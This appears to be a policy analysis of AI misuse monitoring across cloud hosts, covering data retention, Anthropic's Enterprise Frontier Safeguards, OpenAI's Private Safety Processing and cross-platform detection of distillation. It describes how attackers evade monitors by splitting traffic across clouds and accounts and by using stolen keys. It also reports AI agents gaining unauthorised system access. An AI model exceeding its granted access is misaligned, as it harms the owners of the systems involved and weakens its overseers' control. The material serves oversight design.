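Customers can verify some of these settings. In Azure, a property called "ContentLogging" appears only when storage is off, with the value "false". On Bedrock, a customer with an approved exemption will see "none" among the model's allowed modes. But a developer's safety team needs a list of which customers are exempt on which cloud. OpenAI should be able to compile one for Bedrock if AWS does consult OpenAI on each exemption. It has no obvious way to do the same for Azure, since Microsoft describes the approval as its own decision.

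In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI models in use and noted that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not. Fifteen of the 20 already have a commercial technical basis, but Ansari found that this readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the attacker has low or medium skill. A developer that sells through a cloud depends on the cloud provider for that cooperation.

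OpenAI is trying to reduce the conflict. Its existing safety systems for ZDR customers assess each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safeguards across several interactions and still work with ZDR. If it works, a customer could keep its prompts private without giving up the second layer of monitoring. OpenAI announced it for customers of its own API. A cloud provider that hosts OpenAI's models would have to install something similar before its customers could benefit.

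### A worked example: 10 million requests a day

Most flags are false alarms because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers send a model 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag about 95 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
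|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 flags, or 0.94%, are correct. The classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless requests, but there are so many of them that false flags far outnumber correct ones. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags takes about 840 hours, or an eight-hour day for 105 people.

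Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of real flags only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%, nearly 9% of flags would be real and the review would take about 91 hours.

The second layer can also reduce the work. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and false alarms fall on them at random. Only about 15 innocent accounts would then get three or more flags in a day. If five attackers sent the 100 harmful requests, 20 each, the classifier would flag nearly all of them. Reviewers could start with about 20 accounts, five of them real attackers, rather than 10,095 separate prompts. In practice, false alarms cluster, because a security firm or a crime novelist will set off the same classifier every day. An attacker who sends one well-chosen prompt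 would also escape this method. But the example shows how much harder review becomes if a host can't connect requests from the same account.

Microsoft has an AI model review flags first, which also saves time. If the model correctly dismissed 95% of the flags, people would have about 505 left to review, or 42 hours of work. But the model could also dismiss real cases. If it wrongly cleared a tenth of the 95 real cases, no person would review nine or ten of them.

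The speed and quality of this work depend on what the reviewer already knows. A cloud provider knows whose account it is. If its staff could see at once that most flags came from registered security testers, and needed one minute per flag instead of five, the 840 hours would fall to about 170. The developer knows its model better and is more likely to recognise a new way around its safeguards. The customer can ask the employee what the prompt was for, but it may prefer not to report its own staff, and the person reading the provider's email could be the one misusing the model.

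The reviewer also collects about 10,000 false alarms a day. If customers' terms allow it, engineers can use these to make the classifier more accurate, and reducing false alarms would cut the workload most. On Foundry, Anthropic can use what it learns from reviewing flags on Claude to correct its own classifiers. On Azure, Microsoft doesn't use customers' prompts to improve its filter without their consent, and OpenAI doesn't see which requests its model should have refused. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, software has to separate the 95 real cases from the 10,000 false ones, apparently without human review.

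A developer that can't see customers' prompts can still ask its cloud providers to report each month how many requests they flagged for each type of harm, what share of those their reviews confirmed, and how many accounts they suspended. These figures need not identify any customer, and they would let OpenAI or Anthropic see whether a new model was attracting more attempts at misuse than the last one.

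## Deciding who may read the retained records

Monthly totals can show a developer that misuse is rising, but not how an attack works. Anthropic wanted the prompts and answers themselves for its strongest models. In June 2026 it made keeping these records for 30 days a condition of using Claude Fable 5 on every platform. The requirement started a dispute over who should hold the records and who may read them. By the end of the year, Anthropic had agreed to let many large customers hold them.

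### The June rule

The rule took effect on June 9, the day Fable 5 went on sale. It affected organisations that had ZDR, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their prompts.

In its June wording, Anthropic promised that only a small group of approved reviewers could read the records it held, and only if an automated system had flagged the conversation for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The reviewers' software would prevent them from copying or downloading anything, and a tamper-proof log would record each access. The current wording refers to "potential harm" instead of "potential serious harm" and no longer mentions the block on copying, so a customer who relied on the June wording should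 check the terms of its contract.

Customers could limit how much of their traffic the rule covered. On Anthropic's own service, a company could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest. A Foundry customer with ZDR needed a separate Azure subscription for Fable. On Bedrock, the bank from the earlier examples could turn on retention for a single project, letting its programmers use Fable while its customer-service assistant stayed on a model without retention.

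Before calling Fable 5, Bedrock customers also had to select the `provider_data_share` setting, which allowed AWS to keep their prompts and answers and share them with the model's developer. AWS explained in its launch announcement that Anthropic required both 30-day retention and human review. How much AWS kept and shared under this setting depended on the model, so a bank that selected it to use Fable 5 did not thereby send Anthropic its Claude Opus 4.8 traffic.

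This left a gap in the records. When a request to Fable 5 looks harmful in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. Under the launch rules AWS published, Opus's terms applied to that answer, and it did not go to Anthropic. A reviewer at Anthropic could at most have seen the suspicious question, not the answer the user received.

Google Cloud put its conditions in the Advanced AI Safety Addendum. For Fable and Mythos models, it logs every prompt and answer instead of only suspicious prompts, keeps the logs for up to 30 days, and scans them for abuse with automated tools. As with Google's ordinary logs, customers can't encrypt these with their own keys.

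### What customers objected to

Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the retention rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). It kept the rule because it considered retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

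CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This overstates the law, because the GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a legal basis and keeps no more than it needs. But a hospital would have to justify letting another company hold patient records for a month, and many organisations had promised their own clients that no supplier would retain their data.

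Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more practical problems. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. The company may also handle material that only certain people can legally see, such as privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or financial information that isn't yet public. Unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, the company's own security staff are cleared to review this material.

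By Anthropic's account, customers objected more to an outsider reading their records than to monitoring, which they already use to catch dishonest employees. Anthropic had a product to announce that addressed this objection, so its summary deserves some caution. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* similarly describes the complaints as concerns about how Anthropic would store and review information.

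### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI, however, announced on August 19, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed about the technical problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could come from an ordinary administrator, but together they might be preparation for an attack. The companies disagreed only about whether the developer's staff needed to be able to read the text.

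In the main version of Private Safety Processing, the customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff do not. In both versions, software examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the activity's category and severity.

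OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks the decision is wrong can look up the conversations in its own systems and choose to show them to OpenAI in an appeal. The one exception to the rule that staff see nothing is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review, even under ZDR, because US law requires it to report them.

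OpenAI learns very little from the signal. It might learn that the bank's account shows severe cyberattack activity, but the signal would be the same whether the bank's red team was practising breaking into the payment system or an intruder was using the account. OpenAI would have to either suspend a customer that might be innocent or risk leaving an attacker connected while it waited for the bank to explain. Vetting reduces this problem, since OpenAI would already know that an approved Daybreak customer had a red team.

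Encryption alone doesn't keep the text private, because the software has to read the prompts to find a pattern, so some machine must decrypt them first. Privacy then also depends on whether anyone at OpenAI can access that machine. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, discusses tools for limiting that access in his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include confidential computing, which Google also planned for its OpenAI service, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a distant machine is running. With attestation, the bank could release its key only to a machine running the approved detection program.

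Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges. Every time OpenAI improves its detection program, it changes the software that the bank verified, and someone has to check the new version before it gets the key. If the bank's security staff take a month to do that, the bank uses the old version in the meantime. OpenAI did not specify in its August announcement which of these tools Private Safety Processing uses. The company planned to publish a technical paper and begin the rollout in September, for eligible business and API customers but not for people with consumer ChatGPT plans.

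### Anthropic's concession in September

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the retained records in their own cloud storage. Customers' objections probably shaped the system. Anthropic had already worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. It could hardly have done that in the 13 days since OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's preview can at most have affected when Anthropic announced EFS.

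Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement remains the default for Fable, and EFS mainly changes where the records sit. As The Stack reported, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can do so in their own cloud. CX Today's headline, which said Anthropic had dropped the requirement, overstates the change.

Anthropic made a larger concession before EFS was ready by giving eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The public beta of EFS began only in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Some customers could therefore use the models for nearly three months without Anthropic keeping the records it had called essential in August.

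Anthropic presumably thought the risk was acceptable because it knew these companies. But it warns in its own announcement that thieves have used enterprise customers' credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### AWS takes over the review on Bedrock

AWS also changed its terms. The version of its guide that covers Fable 5.1 adds a setting, `aws_review`, that customers must choose before they can call a Fable model. The setting permits storage and review by AWS staff, but not sharing with Anthropic.

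AWS now labels `provider_data_share` a legacy setting. Customers who chose it in June don't have to do anything, because AWS treats it as the broader permission and accepts it for Fable. AWS still recommends switching, because the old setting allows it to share content with developers, which it doesn't do. The bank also has reason to switch because AWS might treat the June permission as still valid if it ever began sharing content.

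An organisation can also forbid both settings across all its accounts, so no programmer can agree to human review on its behalf. Doing so makes Fable unavailable to everyone in the organisation.

Anthropic still decides which customers may use its models on Bedrock with zero retention, and AWS refers applicants to their contact at Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore decide that nobody will keep a customer's prompts, but it can't read the prompts that AWS does keep.

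### Whether Anthropic ever received prompts from Bedrock

AWS and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what happened to Bedrock customers' data before this change. At launch, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, their data would leave AWS's data and security boundary. AWS also stated in its guide that prompts and answers "are shared with Anthropic". But on a page from the same week, Anthropic told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in your AWS environment".

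Anthropic's page is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes a plan. Anthropic told Bedrock customers there that instructions would follow once the models became available, so it wrote the page before anyone could have used Fable on Bedrock. The page was also loosely worded. "Your AWS environment" suggests the customer's own account, but the current version states only that the data stays in AWS.

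AWS controlled the route by which prompts would have left its systems and had built a setting for sharing them, so its statements are the better evidence of what customers agreed to in June. They don't prove that AWS shared any prompts. The newer guide describes sharing with developers as "not supported today", which would be true whether AWS had stopped sharing or had never started.

So Bedrock customers gave AWS permission to share their content with Anthropic, but the published documents don't show whether Anthropic received any prompts. A bank that used Fable 5 on Bedrock before `aws_review` existed should ask AWS in writing whether AWS shared any of its content. If AWS did, Anthropic should already have deleted most of it under the 30-day rule. But Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, so the bank would need to ask about those separately.

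The same contradiction remains on Google Cloud. Google's August terms required Fable 5 customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the records inside Google's systems, or if customers grant a permission that nobody uses, as they now do with the old setting on Bedrock. Google Cloud customers should assume that Anthropic may be able to read their Fable prompts, but anyone judging Anthropic's safeguards should assume that it cannot until Anthropic shows that it receives them.

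### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the bank uses Fable 5.2 through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, and has turned on all of EFS. An employee's prompt passes through the real-time classifiers as before. The prompt and answer then go to the bank's own Amazon S3 storage, encrypted with the bank's key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor AWS keeps a copy, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

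Anthropic's monitoring software scans a rolling window of this stored traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials. Pogorelec cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September as an example of what single-request checks can miss. In that operation, which targeted about 50 organisations, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

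If the software finds such a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The alert contains none of the prompts or answers, so the bank can share it internally without spreading confidential text. The bank's security team collects it from storage or through an API and can add it to the system that already gathers alerts from the rest of the bank's network. An analyst then investigates using the bank's own records and, if necessary, talks to the employee.

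Anthropic's software can still read text encrypted with the bank's key, because it has to read the text to look for patterns. Anthropic explains that, with customer-managed keys in general, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and the cloud's audit log records each time Anthropic uses it. The bank can therefore see every time the software opened its records, and can stop it from opening them again.

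Customers can turn on three parts of EFS separately: storage in their own account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review. Only the last removes Anthropic's staff from review, so a customer could store its records on its own cloud and still allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged ones. When a safety team records that a customer "has EFS", it should also record which parts the customer has turned on.

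Customers give up some features in exchange. Anthropic says that on its own API, the full arrangement blocks batch requests and its hosted version of Claude Managed Agents. On Fable, using a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud provider for the storage and for each read by the monitoring software.

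On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems. Anthropic operates the detection only on the services it runs, although a customer quoted in its announcement, evidently Wells Fargo, praises an arrangement in which "Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic designed the controls to work the same way everywhere, but AWS and Google have to install any improvement on their own platforms. In November, EFS did not yet work on Foundry, even though Anthropic operates Claude there itself.

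EFS also moves work from the developer to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Suppose the bank's 5,000 employees each send 20 requests a day, and the monitoring raises a false alarm for 0.1% of them, the rate from the earlier worked example. Reviewing the resulting 100 false alarms a day, at five minutes each, would occupy one analyst full-time. Software that looks for patterns should raise far fewer alarms than software that judges single requests, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figures. A large bank can hire the analyst, but a regional hospital may let unreviewed alerts accumulate.

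### What the developer can still see and do

The table compares the arrangements for Fable models and OpenAI's alternative. It leaves out requests a developer might make to a cloud provider, such as asking it to suspend someone.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who runs the monitoring | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention on services Anthropic runs | Anthropic | Anthropic | Flagged prompts and answers | Confirm misuse and suspend the customer |
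| Bedrock with `provider_data_share`, from June | AWS, and Anthropic if AWS shared it | Not public | Prompts and answers, if AWS shared them | Review whatever it received |
| Bedrock with `aws_review` | AWS | AWS | No content | Require review and decide who is exempt from retention |
| Google-managed Claude under the addendum | Google | Google | Unclear, because the companies' accounts conflict | Require retention; the rest depends on what it can see |
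| Temporary ZDR on Fable | Nobody | The host, one request at a time | Classifier results, where Anthropic is the host | Suspend the customer, where Anthropic is the host |
| EFS with automated review, on services Anthropic runs | The customer | Anthropic | No content; access to alerts not public | Improve the monitoring and suspend the customer |
| EFS with automated review, on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | The customer | AWS or Google | No content; access to alerts not public | Decide who is eligible |
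| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's key | OpenAI | Category and severity of each alert | Suspend the customer or ask it for evidence |

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI knows that something has happened on a customer's account, even if little else. Anthropic says EFS alerts go directly to the customer and doesn't mention keeping a copy. Help Net Security reported that nobody at Anthropic reads them. If so, software run by Anthropic could detect an attack without the company's enforcement staff knowing about the attack.

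EFS also limits what Anthropic can learn from the stored conversations. Anthropic promises not to use them to train its models or classifiers. If a thief using the bank's account finds a new way past Fable's safeguards, the best record of the method will be in the bank's storage, and Anthropic will get it only if the bank decides to send it.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

If the customer receiving the alerts is the attacker, EFS could be worse than no alerts at all. A company set up to develop malicious software would collect its own Safety Cases, learn which of its methods Anthropic had noticed, and change them.

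Vetting is the main protection against this. Customers have to apply for EFS, and completing the form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* doesn't guarantee access. The customers Anthropic consulted are large banks, insurers, law firms and technology companies. A newly registered firm with no history would probably be refused and stay under standard retention, where staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read what it writes. The protection will weaken if Anthropic relaxes its criteria as it makes EFS more widely available. The application form doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

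The case for sending alerts to the customer is stronger when credentials are stolen, because the customer is then the victim. In the earlier example of the stolen key, the hospital could have checked within minutes whether the programmer who owned the key was at work and had sent those requests. A reviewer at AWS would have had to guess from the text of the requests and then email the address on the account.

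A thief who has stolen a key that only allows calls to the model can't reach the storage where the alerts arrive, but one who has taken over an administrator's account could read the alerts, delete the records or disable the encryption key. The hospital should keep the records in a separate cloud account, run by different people, and copy each Safety Case to another system as soon as it appears.

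The same precautions help against a dishonest employee. A programmer at the bank who uses Claude to plan a theft will not normally see the security team's alerts. A thief on the security team could see them, so the bank also needs to send the alerts to someone outside that team, such as an internal auditor. Banks already divide duties this way for payments.

AI agents that exceed their instructions present a different problem, since there may be no wrongdoer. If the bank tells an agent to fix a slow database, the agent might exploit a flaw to give itself access that nobody granted. Anthropic said in July that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The bank knows what it asked the agent to do, which an outside reviewer cannot tell from the prompts alone, and it has good reason to stop an agent that is damaging its systems.

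That reason is weaker when the damage is to someone else. If the bank's agent breaks into a supplier's network, the Safety Case goes to the bank, which may face a lawsuit if the supplier finds out. The bank's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. Anthropic's descriptions of EFS don't provide for telling the supplier, and Anthropic's staff may not know about the break-in.

Software companies that build products on Claude have mixed motives too. Snowflake, a data company, and Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, both supported EFS in Anthropic's announcement. When one of their customers misuses Claude, the alert may go to the company that sold them the product, which would lose revenue by suspending them.

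The objection is therefore strongest when a company is malicious, or is honest but would rather keep an incident quiet. OpenAI's design handles both cases better than Anthropic's because the developer receives at least the category and severity of every alert, which discloses very little about a customer's business. Anthropic could require the same for severe alerts, or only for those the customer hasn't resolved within a set time, such as two days, without needing to read any prompts.

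### Gaps in the published terms

Anthropic's announcement makes customers' staff responsible for handling alerts but sets no deadline. A bank could apparently ignore a Safety Case about stolen credentials for weeks and keep its access to Fable. The contract may be stricter, but if it isn't, Anthropic has no way of knowing whether customers act on what its monitoring finds.

It is also unclear how long customers must keep the records. The Stack reported that customers can store data under their own retention policies. But Anthropic's 30-day requirement applies wherever it sells these models, and a customer that deleted its records every night would leave the software with only one day of records to examine. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether Fable stops working for a customer that disables the key.

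Anthropic's documents seem inconsistent about whether it keeps flagged conversations under EFS. Its two-year retention rule covers customers with ZDR and makes no exception for EFS, yet EFS depends on Anthropic keeping no copy. A hospital that chose EFS so that no outsider would hold patient records needs a contract term on whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations.

When Anthropic announced EFS, it argued that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires comparing activity across sessions and accounts. EFS keeps each customer's records in separate storage, under separate keys. The monitoring can compare two employees' accounts at the bank, but Anthropic hasn't explained whether the monitoring can compare the bank's traffic with the hospital's.

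The companies also haven't published evidence that the monitoring works equally well when AWS or Google runs it. A large customer with accounts on several platforms could test this. With the companies' permission, its red team could spread the same simulated attack over several days on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS, then compare which platforms produced a Safety Case and how long each took.

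## Detecting misuse spread across several platforms

Each host monitors only its own traffic. AWS can count a customer's suspicious requests on Bedrock, and Google can do so on Agent Platform, but neither sees the other's count. If someone misuses a model through several clouds, each host has only part of the evidence, which may be too little to prompt an investigation.

### An illustration: 45 requests over three clouds

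Suppose three cloud providers each flag any account that makes 20 suspicious requests in a month. One actor makes 45, split evenly among three accounts, one on each cloud. Each provider counts only 15, so none flags the actor, even though the total is more than twice the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch the actor, but innocent accounts set off classifiers too. Suppose they average eight suspicious requests a month and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The chance that an innocent account reaches a threshold of k is then:

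P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁸8ⁱ/i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 raises the number of false flags on each cloud from about 25 to about 1,700 per 100,000 innocent accounts. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 140 hours a month instead of two.

If the providers could combine their counts, they could catch the actor without this extra work. If each innocent customer used only one cloud, the original threshold of 20 would still produce about 25 false flags, and the actor's total of 45 would be far above it. Even if every innocent customer used all three clouds and averaged 24 suspicious requests in total, a joint threshold of 45 would produce only about eight false flags.

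| What the providers compare | Threshold | Catches the actor? | False flags per 100,000 innocent accounts or customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 on one cloud | No | About 25 on each cloud |
| Nothing | 15 on one cloud | Yes | About 1,700 on each cloud |
| Total counts, if innocent customers use one cloud | 20 in total | Yes | About 25 |
| Total counts, if innocent customers use all three | 45 in total | Yes | About 8 |
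| Lists of accounts, if innocent customers use all three | 15 on every cloud | Yes | About 0.5 |

The method in the last row doesn't require providers to exchange counts. Each provider lists the accounts whose count reached 15, and reviewers look only at customers who appear on all three lists. If the counts are independent, an innocent customer has about a one in 200,000 chance of appearing on all three.

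Real counts are not independent. A security-testing firm could appear on all three lists every month, so a match is a reason to review a customer but doesn't prove misuse. The calculation also assumes that accounts on three clouds have already been linked to one actor, which is the hardest step.

### Linking accounts to one actor

Payment and identity records link accounts across platforms most directly. If one card pays for accounts on AWS and Google Cloud, or both accounts list the same company registration number, they probably have the same owner.

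When someone uses a stolen account or API key, the payment records lead investigators to the victim, so investigators can't use them to link the thief's activity on different clouds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks that ran entirely on stolen API keys. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

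Technical indicators can link activity on different platforms. They include the network addresses and timing of requests, and the repeated wording of automated prompts. They are weaker evidence of identity than a verified company name, because unrelated people can share a network or software, but they come from whoever is actually using the account.

Companies can also share alerts. Anthropic might tell AWS that a particular network of accounts has misused Claude, and AWS could then search its own records. This discloses less than handing over raw data, but it works only after one company has noticed something, and in the illustration none has.

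Anthropic can link some accounts itself by comparing requests to its own service with requests to the three cloud versions of Claude that it runs. But Microsoft and AWS handle the billing on their clouds, so Anthropic may have the prompts without the payment details, and on Bedrock it has neither prompts nor payment details. OpenAI can do less of this because it depends on Microsoft and AWS for information about activity outside its own service. Anonymised monthly statistics would not help either company link accounts, because they leave out the necessary identifiers.

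### Distillation through several clouds

The best-documented misuse across platforms is distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when rivals covertly distil Claude, which its terms prohibit. The practice raises safety objections as well as commercial ones, because the new model can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

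Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese companies had obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies bought access from commercial resellers, whose networks of accounts spread traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

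The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a small business application might send in a day. The prompts could also look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Classifiers for dangerous subjects are a poor defence against distillation. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model develop dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either.

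Anthropic doesn't say how much of the traffic went through clouds. Its traffic total may also be too low, since it doesn't receive prompts from Bedrock. It identified the three developers from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases industry partners reported seeing the same actors on their own platforms. It linked the DeepSeek accounts by their identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

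By September, Anthropic had found much larger campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
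| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The five later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

Accounts linked to one reseller may serve more than one actor. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's distillation campaign, the traffic soon moved to a second group, and some of the accounts involved also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributes all of a reseller's accounts to one actor may therefore include customers who had nothing to do with the distillation. Anthropic tries to trace the activity to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning accounts one by one.

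The campaigns also targeted more than one developer. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory describes Chinese companies spreading requests across accounts, models and platforms, including cloud providers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling models including four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and Grok 4, and Moonshot of distilling 18 US models. Even if Anthropic combined its Claude traffic from every cloud, it would see only part of either company's campaign.

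Anthropic notes that OpenAI has publicly warned about distillation since early 2025 and that Google released a threat tracker on it in 2026. These disclosures make it less likely that Anthropic mistook heavy commercial use for an attack, though all three companies have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models.

### Attacks divided into separate jobs

Distillation involves so many requests that a host has a fair chance of noticing those sent through its own platform. An attack on a computer network may need far fewer requests, and the different parts of the attack may not resemble each other.

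In the operation against about 50 organisations, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators did several teams' worth of work in parallel. The operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to carry out reconnaissance on foreign governments, research flaws in security products, develop malicious software and carry out break-ins. They took student data from an education technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The jobs shared tools, infrastructure and campaign records.

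Anthropic doesn't say this operation was spread over several clouds, but its account shows what a split would have hidden. A provider that saw only the research into security products could have mistaken it for the work of a legitimate laboratory, and the provider that saw the break-ins would not have known where the tools came from. Like everyone in the report's cyber cases, the operators used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so if they had worked through Bedrock, AWS would have kept none of their prompts.

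A fraud case in the same report did involve several developers. The operator of a group of dating apps had Claude play invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator also used another developer's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. Its own servers ran on Google Cloud. Each conversation with Claude read like ordinary role play, so only someone who knew how the parts fitted together could see the deception. Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers and gave Apple and Google details of the apps.

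Zhipu also split its work between developers. It gave security puzzles to another US company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to get cybersecurity answers from Fable, then gave up and switched because its staff judged the safeguards on the other two models to be weaker. This is firmer evidence than the anecdotes about cautious German companies that users compare safeguards, although Zhipu compared models rather than clouds.

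### The warnings companies already exchange

The companies that would need to cooperate can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have joined its voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to the forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*. The agreement dates from March 2025 and covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI, as the FMF's *Progress Update* explains. Information about threats can include suspected attackers and the technical indicators that would help another company recognise them, according to the FMF's *FMF Information Sharing*.

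Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three developers were using the forum to detect distillation. But in testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Meserole said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The two accounts are compatible if the companies compare signs of an attack but decide separately how to respond. Just Security's own statement that US companies aren't collaborating to stop distillation seems too strong, because Anthropic also shares indicators directly with other developers and cloud providers.

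Telling a company about an attack doesn't oblige it to act. The Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident response, which it defines as containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. If Anthropic warns AWS about a network of accounts, the warning is useful only if AWS searches for related accounts on Bedrock and reports back. A developer that wants this should require it in the distribution contract, with a deadline.

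Toner (2026) argued to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that efforts against distillation should favour measures, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, that also help with other threats. The dating-app case supports this, because a channel limited to distillation would not have covered what Anthropic learned about the fraud.

### Competition law, privacy and trade secrets

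Competition law makes companies wary of sharing information with rivals, because doing so may lead them to coordinate prices or divide customers. A warning about an attacker does neither, but a list of suspicious accounts also identifies customers. If three cloud providers agreed to refuse the same company, that company might accuse them of a boycott.

According to Just Security, the main obstacle is legal uncertainty. In-house lawyers can't readily approve direct contact between researchers at competing companies, and official advice on a particular arrangement often takes months. US agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The article's writers helped develop the law they recommend, so they have reason to stress the problem. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues instead in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination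 Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. US agencies said in 2014 that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threats, but companies remained nervous about doing so, and Congress protected such sharing by law in 2015. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) says no equivalent protection exists for threats to AI. The bill it summarises, which senators from both parties introduced in July, would create one. A company accused of breaking competition law could defend itself by proving that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed security risk. It would also need internal controls on using the information for other purposes.

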